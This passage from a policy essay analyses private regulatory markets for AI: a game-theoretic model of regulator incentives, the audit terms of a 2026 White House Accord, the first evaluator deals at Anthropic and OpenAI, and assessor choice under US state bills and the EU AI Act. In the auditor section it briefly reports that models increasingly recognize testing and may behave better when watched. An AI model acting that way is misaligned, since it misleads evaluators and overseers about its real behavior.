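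This answer is stronger for drone crashes than for rare disasters. Suppose a private regulator supervises ten AI developers for five years and none of them causes a disaster. If each developer's year counts as an independent test, a developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence, the same limit as for the robot's fifty simulated situations. A lenient regulator could therefore keep its licence for a long time. The government could judge regulators by more frequent events, such as near misses, but regulators would then have a reason to look for clients who report few of them.

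### A race between two companies

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models these incentives as an evolutionary game, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. The game has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first chooses whether to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company with probability $h$, but loses 1 unit of money per client before any government payment. A low-quality regulator breaks even and never catches an unsafe company.

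The companies see this decision before they make their own. They can follow one of three strategies:

- always take safety precautions
- never take them
- take them only under a high-quality regulator

Pairs of companies then race to develop a new AI capability worth $B$. Developing it safely takes time $W$, and the precautions cost $c = 1$. A company that skips them works $s$ times as fast, but a disaster wipes out its gains with probability $1 - p$. A regulator that catches an unsafe company makes it slow down.

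The table gives a company's average payoff in the simplest case, where slowing down means stopping altogether. It uses an invented example with $B/W = 100$, $s = 2$ and a 60% risk of disaster, so $p = 0.4$.

| Company and rival | Payoff | No detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | $B/2W - c$ | 49 | 49 |
| Safe, with an unsafe rival | $hB/W - c$ | −1 | 49 |
| Unsafe, with a safe rival | $ps(1-h)B/W$ | 80 | 40 |
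| Both unsafe | $ps(1-h^2)B/2W$ | 40 | 30 |

Without detection, a company earns more by skipping precautions, whether its rival takes them (80 against 49) or skips them (40 against −1). Both companies therefore skip them and earn 40 each, although they would earn 49 each if both took them. With 50% detection, a company earns more by taking precautions, whatever its rival does. In this example, any detection rate above about 39% has the same effect.

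Suppose skipping safety precautions makes a company $s$ times as fast. When the prize is large and nobody checks, companies tend to settle on taking precautions only if the risk of disaster exceeds $1-1/(3s)$, even though their combined payoff is higher with precautions once the risk exceeds $1-1/s$. Bova and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone. It runs from 50% to 83% if skipping precautions doubles a company's speed, and from 17% to 72% if it makes the company 20% faster.

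At risks below the dilemma zone, a good regulator can make companies take precautions that leave them worse off. With a 10% risk and $s = 2$, two unsafe companies would earn 90 each, but a detection rate above about 73% would force both to be safe and earn only 49. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation. The label depends on whose losses count, because these payoffs include only the companies' own losses from a disaster. If a disaster would also harm millions of other people, precautions could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

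### Paying for catches or for vigilance

High-quality regulation costs money, so regulators will not choose it unless somebody pays for it. A flat government payment to every regulator doesn't help, because low-quality regulators receive it too. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A *bounty incentive* pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays a regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behavior it should have caught.

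Suppose the payment is 3 units per client, a high-quality regulator catches half of unsafe companies, and the government discovers every case a regulator misses. The table shows each regulator's profit per client.

| What the companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take precautions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
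| Take them only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always take them | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Bounties work at first, because regulators earn 0.5 by investing in quality while companies are reckless. But companies then learn to behave safely in front of good regulators, who catch nobody, collect no bounties and lose 1 per client. Regulators stop investing as a result, and the companies go back to skipping precautions.

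Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator that deters its clients from skipping precautions earns 2, while a low-quality regulator with the same clients earns nothing. Good regulation can therefore spread if the detection rate is high enough to deter companies and the payment covers the cost of quality. It is less secure if companies come to take precautions whatever their regulator does, because a low-quality regulator then earns 3, compared with 2 for a high-quality one. This gives regulators a reason to lower their standards, and skipping precautions can become profitable again.

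The government also has to check the regulators. If it catches only a fraction $q$ of the unsafe companies that regulators miss, a low-quality regulator whose clients respond to quality keeps $3(1-q)$ on average. High quality pays better only if $q$ is more than a third. With a payment of 1.5 instead of 3, $q$ would have to be more than two thirds.

In the full model, Bova and colleagues found that vigilant incentives can sustain a market that deters reckless development, while bounties destabilize the market. Unless a disaster would do great harm to outsiders, they recommend against very generous payments, which lead to more overregulation. They also found that a regulatory market balances risk and overregulation much better than direct government regulation when the government is unsure how large the risks are.

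### Adding the choice of regulator

Bova and colleagues describe a market where companies choose their regulators, but their model matches each company with a regulator and lets the company decide only how safe to be. The results therefore concern how to pay regulators, and do not answer either the weak or the strong form of the question.

Judging by the invented figures, the omission could matter a lot. A company with a safe rival earns 49 if it has a high-quality regulator and takes precautions. It would earn 80 if it could switch to a low-quality regulator and skip them. It would therefore be willing to pay up to 31 to switch, and a regulator would gain by giving up a government payment of 3 to receive that. To deter this, the government would have to withhold far more than 3 or withdraw the licence, and it would have to discover the deal in time.

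The model also leaves out some ways a market could go wrong. Its low-quality regulators miss everything, whereas a real one might catch obvious problems and overlook expensive ones. The model also has 50 companies, so no single client matters much to a regulator. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, and an auditor that offends one may lose a large part of its income.

### The audit terms of the White House Accord

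President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The Accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
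2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal,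 2026) adds that there are no clear penalties for missing a date.

The developer selects the auditor. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a clause committing each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The developer presumably also pays, since the companies are to "hire" an auditor, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments include no standard fee or central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment.

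Nobody outside the company has to approve the choice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the Accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the Accord does leave these points undefined. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigor.

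None of the four layers prevents a developer from replacing its auditor after a bad report, or from agreeing on a narrower scope with the new auditor. The main obstacle is the board committee, which would have received the bad report and would have to make sure the company fixed the problem. The strength of this obstacle depends on the directors, because the Accord doesn't require the company to publish the report or send it to the government.

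Developers also have a good deal of control over what the auditor checks. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. The companies must hire their auditors a month before their internal minimum standards are due. They have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually give them less freedom to set their own. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

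### The first auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI named outside evaluators before the deadline. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are stricter than anything in the Accord, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

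In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations will begin with pilot assessments. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估* from 钛媒体, their experts will be able to examine OpenAI's internal models, source code and training data. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four groups good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On September 12, Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees. A developer can thus choose a demanding auditor and still limit what the auditor sees.

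Access matters because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, says Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI suggests that evaluators compare versions of a model saved during training to find out when a worrying behavior first appeared. An evaluator that receives only the finished model cannot do this. Several evaluators also said they needed more details, ideally backed by legislation, to know whether they would be independent overseers or suppliers working on the companies' terms.

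### State bills on independent verification

Some US proposals would have a public authority approve the private organizations that audit AI developers. Supporters now usually call these auditors *independent verification organizations*. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, called them "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Its original version would have let the state's attorney general designate them for renewable three-year terms and revoke a designation. A developer could have volunteered for certification by one of these organizations and gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries its models caused. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

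The bill resembled a regulatory market, except that developers would not have had to buy regulatory services. Certification by any designated body would have given a developer legal protection, so a developer interested only in that protection would have looked for the easiest certificate to get. The attorney general's power to revoke a body's designation would have counteracted this incentive, and Clark and Hadfield's proposal also relies on a power to revoke.

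California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they use outside evaluators. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

### Choosing an assessor under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets some developers choose how their systems are assessed and who assesses them. Before selling an AI system that the law classes as high-risk, a company must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, such as screening job applicants, the company carries out this check itself.

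Under Article 43, the developer of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may check the system itself if it has fully applied the official European technical standards. It may instead pay a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated, and must do so if it has not fully applied the standards. The developer may choose any notified body in the EU, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, in which case a public supervisor does the assessment.

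The Act contains two safeguards against shopping around for a favorable assessment. A developer must declare when it applies that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. Under Article 45, notified bodies must also tell one another which approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. A developer can still apply elsewhere after a refusal, but the second assessor should know about the first one's decision. This goes further than US rules on credit ratings, under which an issuer can keep an unfavorable preliminary rating secret.

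These safeguards don't stop a developer from choosing a notified body with a reputation for leniency in the first place, and they don't apply to a developer that is allowed to check its own system. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk requirements, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate articles of the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but don't need a certificate from a notified body.

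### Predicting what developers will choose

The Accord allows a developer to look for a lenient auditor, but that doesn't mean any developer will. Credit ratings and Gujarat's audits are reasons to expect that some will. A critical report could delay a model's release while a competitor moves ahead, and the developer decides whether to hire the same auditor again.

The first appointments are weak evidence that developers are not seeking the most lenient auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI picked groups that specialize in finding dangerous behavior in models, and Anthropic let METR publish its results. They probably would not have done this if they had wanted the least demanding auditors available. Developers may gain more from a credible auditor than from a lenient one while customers, employees and governments are paying attention. But these are early choices by two companies, made before any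 auditor hired under the Accord has had to report something that would delay an important release.

METR could also be harder to pressure because it works with both companies and few organizations can do the same job. A developer that dropped METR after a bad report would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement. That would change if many new firms entered the market and developers could more easily find one willing to accept a narrow scope. To detect such a change, outsiders would need to know which auditors each developer approached, what access it offered them and why any of them left.
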